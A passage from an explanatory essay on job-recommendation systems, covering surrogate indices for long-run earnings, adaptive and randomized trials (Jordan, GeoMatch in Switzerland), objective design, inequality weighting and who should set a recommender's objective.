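Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without creating any interest, so an index based on clicks alone would wrongly predict more sales. Detroit's temporary-agency placements pose a similar problem for job recommenders. A client placed through an agency and another in a direct-hire job might earn the same for a few months but have different prospects afterwards. Adding contract type to the early outcomes would help. The problem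 gets worse if a service trains an algorithm to maximize the index, because the algorithm will favour anything that raises the early measures, whether or not it raises later earnings.

### Nine years of results from the first eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, the Californian experiment in which Riverside County's work-first programme had large early effects that later faded. They treated Riverside as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. The older data covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego but did not identify who had been in the programme there. They set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict the programme's effect on average employment and earnings over all 36 quarters.

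| Estimate | Effect on employment | Effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | 6.4 points | $249 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters | 11.7 points | $327 |
| Index from one quarter | 1.1 points | $42 |
| Index from three quarters | 4.2 points | $155 |
| Index from six quarters | 6.1 points | $239 |
| Index from twelve quarters | 6.5 points | $249 |

Treating the early effect as lasting would have overstated the employment gain by more than 80%. Technology companies often do something similar, using the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports on industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate".

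The test was somewhat easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used for the prediction. Without them, the index still comes close to the experimental result over the remaining seven and a half years. It implies an effect of 5.0 points and $221 a quarter, compared with the actual 5.3 points and $233. But an average over those years doesn't show whether the index would predict the ninth year accurately, which matters when one programme may eventually overtake another.

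The match for earnings is also partly luck. Two other calculations based on the same assumptions gave about $280. With all 36 quarters, the index should reproduce the measured effect exactly. It gives $211 instead, probably because the calculation adjusts for small differences in background between the programme and control groups. If $211 is the better benchmark, the six-quarter estimate is 13% too high. The measured effect has a standard error of about $84, so we can't tell from the data which figure is closest to the true effect.

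The researchers then put the later results back in the data and tested the assumptions directly. Surrogacy held up fairly well. Among Riverside residents with the same background and the same outcomes in the first six quarters, employment over the nine years was only 0.4 percentage points higher for people in the programme, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When people were matched on outcomes from only the first quarter, the gap was 5.2 points.

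Comparability did not hold in the test, since Riverside residents had 1.1 points lower employment and $74 lower quarterly earnings than people elsewhere with the same early record. But if everyone in Riverside does worse by the same amount, the shortfall cancels out when the programme group is compared with the control group. It biases the estimate only if it varies with early outcomes, for instance if early jobs in Riverside were less likely to last.

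Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would be compatible with any employment effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points, so nearly all of the method's precision comes from that assumption. The Californian test supports the assumption for welfare recipients in one state and one period. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogate indices that researchers have checked against long experiments, so that a service could use one that had already worked for a similar programme.

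### Training whose benefit has not appeared yet

Suppose a service adds a six-month course to the earlier comparison as a third programme. After six months, participants' employment rate is 10 points lower than it would have been without the course, and their average monthly earnings are €80 lower. The formula predicts a loss of 200 + 640 = €840 a year. If the course raises earnings by €1,500 a year from the second year on, the index has ranked the best of the three programmes last, and below offering no programme.

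In the older data, most people with low early earnings were having trouble finding work. The formula therefore predicts the same low long-run earnings for someone taking a course as for someone employers keep turning down. Surrogacy fails because their long-run earnings differ even when their early records are the same.

Adding more people to the data would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. Waiting until some time after the course would help, as would adding early outcomes that reflect what people learned, such as a certificate or a skills test. In Addis Ababa, an index based on pay after eight months would probably have missed the application workshop's later effect on earnings. One that included permanent contracts might have captured part of it.

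The problem also appears in real data. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) used the randomized evaluation of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random into two sets, hid the fourth-year results in one and hid who had been offered Job Corps in the other. They predicted fourth-year results from work and pay in the second and third years. Because the split was random, comparability held by design, so any systematic error had to come from a failure of surrogacy.

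| Effect in the fourth year | Weekly earnings | Share of weeks employed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in the experiment | $15.30 | 2.9 points |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | 0.8 points |
| Hung and Chen's corrected index | $16.43 | 3.5 points |

The standard index's estimates were less than half of the actual earnings gain and less than a third of the employment gain, even though it predicted only one year ahead. Among people with the same background and the same results in the second and third years, those who had been offered Job Corps earned $8.60 a week more in the fourth year (p = 0.045).

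Hung and Chen think the cause is unmeasured ability. Able people earn more both early and late, which hides how giving up early earnings to train can raise later ones. To correct for this, they used two signs of ability, a high-school equivalency certificate and English as a mother tongue.

The corrected estimate is close to the experiment's, but its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, which also includes the standard index's estimate. The correction also requires mother tongue to have no link to later earnings beyond ability, background and early work, which is hard to believe where employers value fluent English. And it still assumes that training affects later earnings only through the early outcomes in the data, so it can't account for a course that teaches something that raises earnings only in the fourth year. The evidence that the standard index fell short here is therefore stronger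 than the evidence for this correction.

### Steering by employment after six weeks

An early measure can do more harm when an algorithm acts on it while a programme is still running. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, by Caria, Gordon and colleagues, describes a trial that the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organization, ran in Jordan in 2019. It enrolled 3,770 people, about half Syrian refugees and half Jordanians. Each person got a cash grant of 65 dinars (about a month's spending), information on how to show employers their skills, a nudge to keep up their job search, or nothing.

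The algorithm learned as the trial went on. It divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience, and checked who had paid work six weeks after getting help. It then assigned each option to new arrivals with probability

0.8 × p_best + 0.05

where p_best is the estimated probability that this option works best for the person's group. An option with a 60% chance of being best would go to 53% of new arrivals. The 0.05 guarantees that every option keeps getting some participants, so the researchers can still measure its effect.

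After six weeks, no option had a detectable effect on average employment. The algorithm therefore had little to learn from, so the overall share assigned to each option stayed near 25%, and adaptive assignment raised employment by only about 0.2 percentage points over equal shares. For the Syrians, the results differed in later interviews. The table shows the effects on employment in percentage points.

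| | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | +1.3 | +5.2 | +3.8 |
| Information | −0.4 | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Nudge | +0.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| Employment rate without help | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |

Cash also raised the refugees' earnings by about two-thirds after four months and nearly doubled the share who still had the job they had held at two months. The evidence for the employment and earnings effects weakens somewhat after correcting for multiple tests, since the study tried three kinds of help.

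Measurement was probably a large part of the problem with the six-week results. The second interview came less than three weeks after the first, yet recorded employment among Syrians who got no help more than tripled. A stranger made the six-week calls, whereas staff whom the participants already knew conducted the later interviews. Caria and colleagues suspect that refugees were more willing to tell these staff about informal work. An early outcome can therefore mislead because people don't report it truthfully, as well as because it comes too soon.

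The researchers simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had targeted employment at two months. About 13.4% of participants would have been in work, compared with 12.4% under equal shares and 11.2% with no help. The simulation treats the measured effects as the true ones, so it may be optimistic. Employment at two months would also have been an imperfect target, because information looked almost as good as cash at that point, but by four months its effect was half as large.

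An employment target could also have been misleading for the Jordanians. Four months after a cash grant, their employment rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, though this could be due to chance, and their score on an index of well-being was slightly higher. Caria and colleagues suggest that the cash may have let some of them turn down undesirable jobs.

The later an outcome is measured, the fewer assignments it can guide. The trial enrolled people for about ten months, so results at six weeks could guide assignment for everyone who arrived after the first six weeks. Results at four months could have guided assignment only for people who arrived in the last six months, and results at one year would have come too late for anyone. This is why Caria and colleagues suggest that future trials base assignment on a set of early outcomes that predicts long-run welfare.

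Some evidence for estimating long-run outcomes from early results comes from outside the labour market. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target. A rule based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue beat existing practice, while rules that maximized revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat it. However, career earnings are harder to predict than 18 months of revenue, and a job seeker's early earnings, unlike a customer's early payments, can fall because she is on a training course.

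### Placing refugees where they are likely to find work soon

GeoMatch, a system from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford and ETH Zurich, recommends where in a country a refugee should live, which steers people more strongly than a list of vacancies does. It uses the records of earlier arrivals to predict a new refugee's chance of early employment in each possible location. It then looks for the assignment of refugees to locations with the best predicted results overall.

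The designers trained the American version of the model on more than 30,000 refugees and tested it on people who arrived in late 2016. According to Stanford's *An AI Solution for Refugee Resettlement*, the model predicted that its placements would more than double the median refugee's chance of finding work in the first 90 days. In Swiss data, the projected employment rate rose from 15% to 26%.

Ninety days is very early to judge a decision that may shape someone's next decade. A town with a meat-packing plant that hires people who don't speak the local language would score well even if its workers rarely learned the language or moved on to better jobs. The method can predict any outcome in the records, so designers could replace early employment with a surrogate index for earnings if they had older data on refugees to fit the index.

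The projected gains are also uncertain, for the same reason that targeted training programmes looked too good. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which uses refugee placement as a case study, points out that such projections compare the employment a model predicts under the new placements with actual employment under the old ones. Suppose a refugee had the same 15% chance of a job in all 26 Swiss cantons, and each prediction had an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The canton with the highest prediction would then appear to offer about a 25% chance, although moving there would gain the refugee nothing. The real errors may be much smaller, and limited places keep many people from getting their top canton, but such a projection can't show how much of the gain is real.

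A randomized trial compares jobs that people actually got. Switzerland began testing GeoMatch in 2020 and, according to Stanford HAI, introduced it as a large randomized trial. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* reported the results in September 2026. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the people dealing with them know who is in which group, so the gain in employment is unlikely to come from officials trying harder for refugees whom the algorithm had placed. The research team took no payment from the Swiss government for developing or running the tool.

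This is much stronger evidence than the projections, but an employment gain alone doesn't show whether the jobs paid well or had good prospects. In a statement quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), the Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, said the expected benefits were higher employment and lower welfare costs. A quick job with poor prospects can deliver both for a while. Testing began in 2020, so Swiss records may soon cover enough years to check whether the placements that raised early employment also raised later earnings.

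## What a better objective would contain

A surrogate index can give an early estimate of later earnings, but a service still has to decide whether earnings are all that matters and how many years should count. Writing the objective out in full makes those decisions visible. For one job seeker and one vacancy, the expected gain from an application over T months could be

p × [sum over months t = 1 to T of S(t) × (w(t) + a − v)]

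where

- p is the hiring probability
- S(t) is the chance that she still has the job in month t
- w(t) is her pay in month t, meaning hourly pay times hours, including any raises
- a is the monthly value to her of everything else about the job, such as the commute and the shifts (it can be negative)
- v is the monthly value of continued search, which she gives up while she works

Multiplying this sum by the probability that the job seeker applies gives the value of showing her the vacancy. A system that counts hires replaces the sum with the same number for every job.

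| Part of the objective | Data that exist | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hire | Applications, recorded hires | Contractors report very short or sham jobs as hires |
| Pay | Posted wages, tax and social insurance records | Employers advertise the top of a pay range that few people get |
| Hours | Posted hours, payroll records in some countries | Employers advertise full-time work, then cut shifts |
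| Expected duration | Contract type, start and end dates of past jobs | Employers keep people on the books with hardly any work |
| Later wage growth | Several years of earnings records | Firms start people on low pay so that later raises look large |
| Non-wage features | Distance, vacancy text, surveys of recent hires | Employers add phrases such as "flexible hours" to every advertisement |
| Value of continued search | Benefit entitlement, job finding by similar people, lowest acceptable wage | An agency sets it too low, which makes almost any job look like a gain |

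Public employment services already hold much of this information. The French records that Bied and colleagues used include each vacancy's posted wage, weekly hours, contract type and location. But an employer can easily change an advertisement, so it is safer to predict pay, hours and duration from what happened to the firm's earlier hires. New firms have no such history, so a service would have to use averages for similar firms.

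### What job duration reveals

How long people stay in a job looks like the best single addition to a count of hires, because people tend to leave jobs that don't suit them. Choi and Milone (2026), in *Human Capital in Context*, trained a model to score how well a worker suits a firm, using only the timing of departures as the outcome. Their data cover 101 million workers and 8.4 million firms.

On a scale from −1 to 1, a score 0.1 higher is associated with 48% lower odds that the job ends in a given year and with 7.9% higher pay, although the model used no pay data. The pay difference shrinks to 1.3% after adjusting for some workers earning more everywhere and some firms paying everyone more. About a quarter of the variation in the score is specific to the pairing of worker and firm. A recommender needs to score pairs that never formed, and the model can do this.

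Choi and Milone point out that job duration can misrepresent match quality, since a bad match may last because changing jobs is difficult and a good one may end because another firm poaches the worker. The link between the score and pay disappears in long-lasting jobs, which is consistent with some bad matches lasting. A recommender trained on duration alone could therefore favour employers whose workers cannot easily leave. The model's inputs also include each worker's predicted gender and ethnicity, and a job recommender that copied the model would use them to decide which vacancies people see.

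### Two jobs and a choice of horizon

Suppose a job seeker gets €1,200 a month in benefits and a recommender has one place left on her list.

- Job A has a 10% hiring chance, pays €2,000 a month and lasts 6 months.
- Job B has a 6% hiring chance, pays €2,300 a month and lasts 24 months.

A system that ranks jobs by hiring chance ranks A first. The following comparison of her expected gains treats benefits as the value of continued search and ignores discounting, non-wage features and whatever follows each job. Over 24 months, A is worth 0.10 × €800 × 6 = €480 and B is worth 0.06 × €1,100 × 24 = €1,584. Over six months, A is still worth €480, but B only €396. B's expected gain grows by €66 with each month counted, so it overtakes A's after about seven months.

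Better data could correct the estimated hiring chances or durations, but they can't show whether six months or two years is the right period. A person about to lose her flat may reasonably care most about the next six months.

Data can help estimate what follows each job, which matters a lot in this example. If A led straight to another 14 months of work at the same pay, it would be worth €1,600 over two years and would beat B. A service that ignored this would undervalue temporary jobs that often lead to further work. In Detroit, temporary jobs mostly didn't lead to further work, but that finding covers only one city's temporary agencies.

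The benefit agency would choose differently from the worker at some time horizons. Ignoring taxes, its expected saving is €1,200 for each month the worker would be employed, multiplied by the chance of being hired.

| Horizon | Worker's gain, A | Worker's gain, B | Benefit savings, A | Benefit savings, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | **€480** | €396 | **€720** | €432 |
| 9 months | €480 | **€594** | **€720** | €648 |
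| 24 months | €480 | **€1,584** | €720 | **€1,728** |

At nine months, B is better for her and A is better for the agency, which saves more under A until the tenth month. Bied and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that the service cares only about job seekers' welfare. That assumption is clear, but it leaves out the legitimate interest of the people who pay for benefits. Adding the two amounts gives expected wages, and by that measure B is better from the ninth month on. Counting a euro of public savings the same as a euro for an unemployed person is also a choice, and many people would give the unemployed person's euro more weight.

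### Recommenders trained on later pay

A few systems already aim at later pay. *Career Path Recommendations for Long-term Income Maximization* (Avlonitis, Lavi et al., 2023) used Dutch records from the staffing company Randstad to train a recommender to maximize income over ten years. The recommender learned by trial and error in a simulated labour market with 142 common jobs. The careers it recommended paid about 5% more than the ones people had followed, although 11–13% of people would have earned less. The simulation assumes that applying takes no time or money, that nobody is ever out of work and that applicants don't compete, so the 5% doesn't predict what real job seekers would gain.

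Software can exploit flaws in an objective without anyone intending it. In a version of the simulation that took account of people's whole work history, a simple rule told people to apply for whichever job had the highest hiring chance multiplied by salary. Simulated income rose by 79% because people of every background kept applying for the best-paid job in the data until they got it. The records of senior hires often lacked their earlier experience, so the hiring model gave everyone a small chance of getting, say, a senior post in finance. Each part added to an objective adds prediction errors that the ranking can exploit.

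*Recommending Career Transitions to Job Seekers Using Earnings Estimates, Skills Similarity* (2024) describes an algorithm running in five US states that uses similar ideas. It estimates which career changes raised earnings and employment for similar people, then combines these estimates with skill similarity and the number of current vacancies. RIPL, a non-profit that builds such tools, also uses state records to find training programmes that raised past participants' earnings.

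Indiana built its recommender, Pivot, into the website where people claim unemployment benefits. The state trained it on linked education and employment records "to maximize career outcomes", according to the Indiana Office of Technology's *Pivot*. Richardson's *Early Data Shows Indiana’s Pivot Workforce Recommendation Engine Producing Positive Results* reports that people who moved into recommended jobs gained $2.15 an hour on average, compared with $1.42 for those who didn't follow the recommendations.

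These figures are not evidence that Pivot raised anyone's pay. Pivot is designed to suggest better-paid work, so people who end up in a suggested job will tend to have larger raises even if they would have found it without Pivot. Indiana has the wage records to test whether Pivot raises pay and would only need to choose at random who sees the suggestions.

"Retention" can also mean staying on a platform rather than in a job. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) tested a "retention-focused" recommender on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese platform where recruiters contact candidates. It showed recruiters more of the candidates who had received few messages, in the hope that they would keep using the platform. The odds of leaving were about 4% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Giving neglected candidates more exposure may well help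 them, but the measure counts anyone who stops logging in as a loss, including people who have found jobs they like.

### Stated wishes and user control

A service that predicts earnings well still has to decide how much weight to give those predictions when they conflict with what a person asks for. Someone who wants to be home when school ends may gladly accept lower pay, but a ranking by earnings would keep putting better-paid jobs above the ones that fit her hours. But people often don't know which jobs are available or how likely they are to get them. The list built from stated wishes got the lowest ratings in the French field tests, but the agency had chosen the list's weights, so this is weak evidence against letting people choose their own weights.

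Pivot gives users limited control. They mark each suggestion with a green, yellow or red face and can add a reason, such as "too much training". Indiana has also planned a display that compares occupations by earnings, training time and demand. Michigan's Career Explorer has two versions (O'Leary, 2025). The one for frontline staff uses models trained on programme records, while the self-service one gives clients labour market information and lets them weigh it themselves.

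A service could also ask how soon the person needs money. In the two-job example, someone who answered "within six months" would see A first, and someone who answered "I can plan for two years" would see B first. Other settings could cover the longest commute and the fewest hours the person would accept, and how much pay they would give up for a permanent contract. People could then choose different time horizons, and the service would not have to set one for everybody.

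Such settings solve only part of the problem. Many people will probably never change them, so whoever picks the defaults picks the objective for those users. Job seekers may also hide what they want if they think a caseworker will see it. In Switzerland, a person can lose her benefits for refusing a job that the authorities consider suitable, even if it pays less than her last one, so entering a high minimum wage could feel risky. To get honest answers, a service should not show these settings to the staff who monitor job searches.

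### Extra weight for the worst-off

Settings for individual users can't decide who gets a scarce training place. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, propose a way to give more weight to people with poor prospects. A service normally adds up everyone's predicted outcomes y and picks the assignment with the highest total. They instead add up

y^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or log(y) when ε = 1

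The number ε sets the service's aversion to inequality, meaning how much more weight it gives to a gain for someone who starts from a lower level. At ε = 0, equal gains count equally for everyone. At ε = 1, a small gain for someone with an expected two months of work in the next year counts four times as much as the same gain for someone with eight.

Ana and Ben needed the same training place, which would raise Ana's chance of avoiding long unemployment from 20% to 22% and Ben's from 50% to 65%. At ε = 1, Ben's gain counts as 0.26 and Ana's as 0.10, so Ben gets the place. At ε = 2 they are almost tied, at 0.46 and 0.45, and at any higher value Ana gets it. Ministers could debate the value of ε in public more easily than a preference for Ana hidden in the cut-offs of a risk score.

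Körtner and Bach applied the method to Swiss records on job seekers, with five options for each person. It shifted gains towards people with worse predicted outcomes and moderately reduced the average gain. They calculated this from past data, so the result depends on the estimated programme effects being right. The loss in the average gain would be larger where the programmes mainly help people who already have good prospects.

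Services apply such weights even if they never write them down. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) develops a way to infer them by comparing how a policy ranks people with how much each person benefits, and tests it on PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. By the same reasoning, a service that gave Ana the place would be giving her at least 7.5 times Ben's weight.

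### Who sets the objective

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks the choice of objective matters more than how well a system optimizes it. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he argues that when AI harms people, the algorithm has usually done what its owners wanted. The owners control the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build it, and they choose an objective that suits them. In *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), Kasy adds that people's aims differ, so any single objective creates winners and losers, and somebody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. He wants the people affected to share control over objectives, in workplaces as well as through governments.

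The argument fits commercial job boards well, but public services less well. Indeed's ranking depends partly on what employers pay, and making it more accurate would not change whose interests it serves. France Travail, a public service, had no profit to make from its matching weights, yet the list that imitated them reached only 24% of the model's optimum. Job seekers there seem to have lost more from a badly specified objective than from a conflict over who controlled it.

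Democratic control doesn't guarantee an objective that job seekers would choose, either. An elected government set the target of 1.5 million checks on French job seekers, and unemployed people are a minority of voters. Kasy could answer that job seekers should have a direct say, such as seats on the body that sets the weights. In his review of the book, Autor (2026) writes that informed citizens can judge what a system maximizes, what data it uses and which options it chooses from. But he expects many readers to be uneasy with Kasy's remedies, which include giving reformers leverage over the profits of the companies that control AI.

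Public control also requires that outsiders can tell whether a system is working, which is a good argument for using placements as the objective. An auditor can confirm from a payroll record that someone started work. With the seven-part objective, the auditor would have to assess forecasts of job duration and wage growth, as well as the weights given to commuting and to the worst-off. An agency that disliked a result could adjust one of these numbers and defend almost any ranking. Employers and contractors would also have more measures to manipulate.

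Placement counts are easier to check than to interpret, because a contractor can report a high placement rate without having helped anyone. A service can avoid much of this problem by using one measure to rank vacancies and another to judge the ranking. The ranking formula can be complex if its designers test it on a simple outcome, such as average earnings over five years compared with a control group. An auditor could then tell whether the formula helps people earn more without examining how it works, but would still need to examine it for discrimination.

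### A testing plan

No trial has yet compared a ranking optimized for quick hires with one optimized for long-run earnings. A public employment service could run one by randomly assigning newly registered job seekers. A small control group would get the ordinary search page, and everyone else would get recommendations from one of the two rankings. To measure displacement, the service would also have to vary the share of job seekers who get recommendations from area to area.

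Every new cohort should have a control group, because the software and the labour market keep changing. The group can be small. Suppose the standard deviation of people's average earnings equals the mean, counting people without work as zero. By the usual statistical standards, a 5% control group would then be enough to detect a 3% change in average earnings once about 184,000 people had joined the trial. Comparing the two rankings requires more people, because the difference between them is probably smaller. With 300,000 people on each, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.7%. France Travail has more than six million people registered, which is enough for both comparisons.

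The control group loses little by going without a personal ranking, since its members can still search every vacancy. Withholding scarce help, such as training, is more serious. In *Balancing Learning and Targeting in Predictive Allocation*, Wilder and Welle discuss how a programme can learn what its services achieve while still helping people in need. One simple way is to guarantee places to the most urgent cases and hold a lottery among people close to the cut-off, much as Kentucky did when places ran short.

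The trial needs earnings records for every participant, including people who leave the register without telling the service why. A statistical office or research institute could link these records to the trial data and return only group averages, so no caseworker sees a former client's pay. Earnings records don't show commutes, stress or satisfaction, so the researchers should also survey a random sample of each group after one year and after five.

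The service should publicly register its main outcome before anyone joins. Total earnings over five years, counting people out of work as earning zero, would be a sensible choice because this measure covers finding a job, keeping it and getting raises. Secondary outcomes could include hours, satisfaction, benefit payments and earnings among the 25% of people with the worst predicted prospects. A surrogate index can guide decisions in the meantime if the researchers compare its predictions with actual earnings as the data come in.

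The registration should also set the minimum gain in five-year earnings that the long-run ranking must produce. If the ranking falls short, the service should go back to ranking by the chance that a recommendation leads to a hire. Placements are a reasonable default because they are easier to measure and explain.

An employment service can publish its target briefly. Bied's registration of the second French field test states in one sentence that the system ranks vacancies by the estimated chance of being hired. A fuller statement would add the horizon, the weights, the default settings and who approved them, and the service would update it whenever one of these changed. The service should show its exact formula for reading vacancies to an independent auditor but not publish it, because employers could write their advertisements to suit it. The public should see the auditor's findings.
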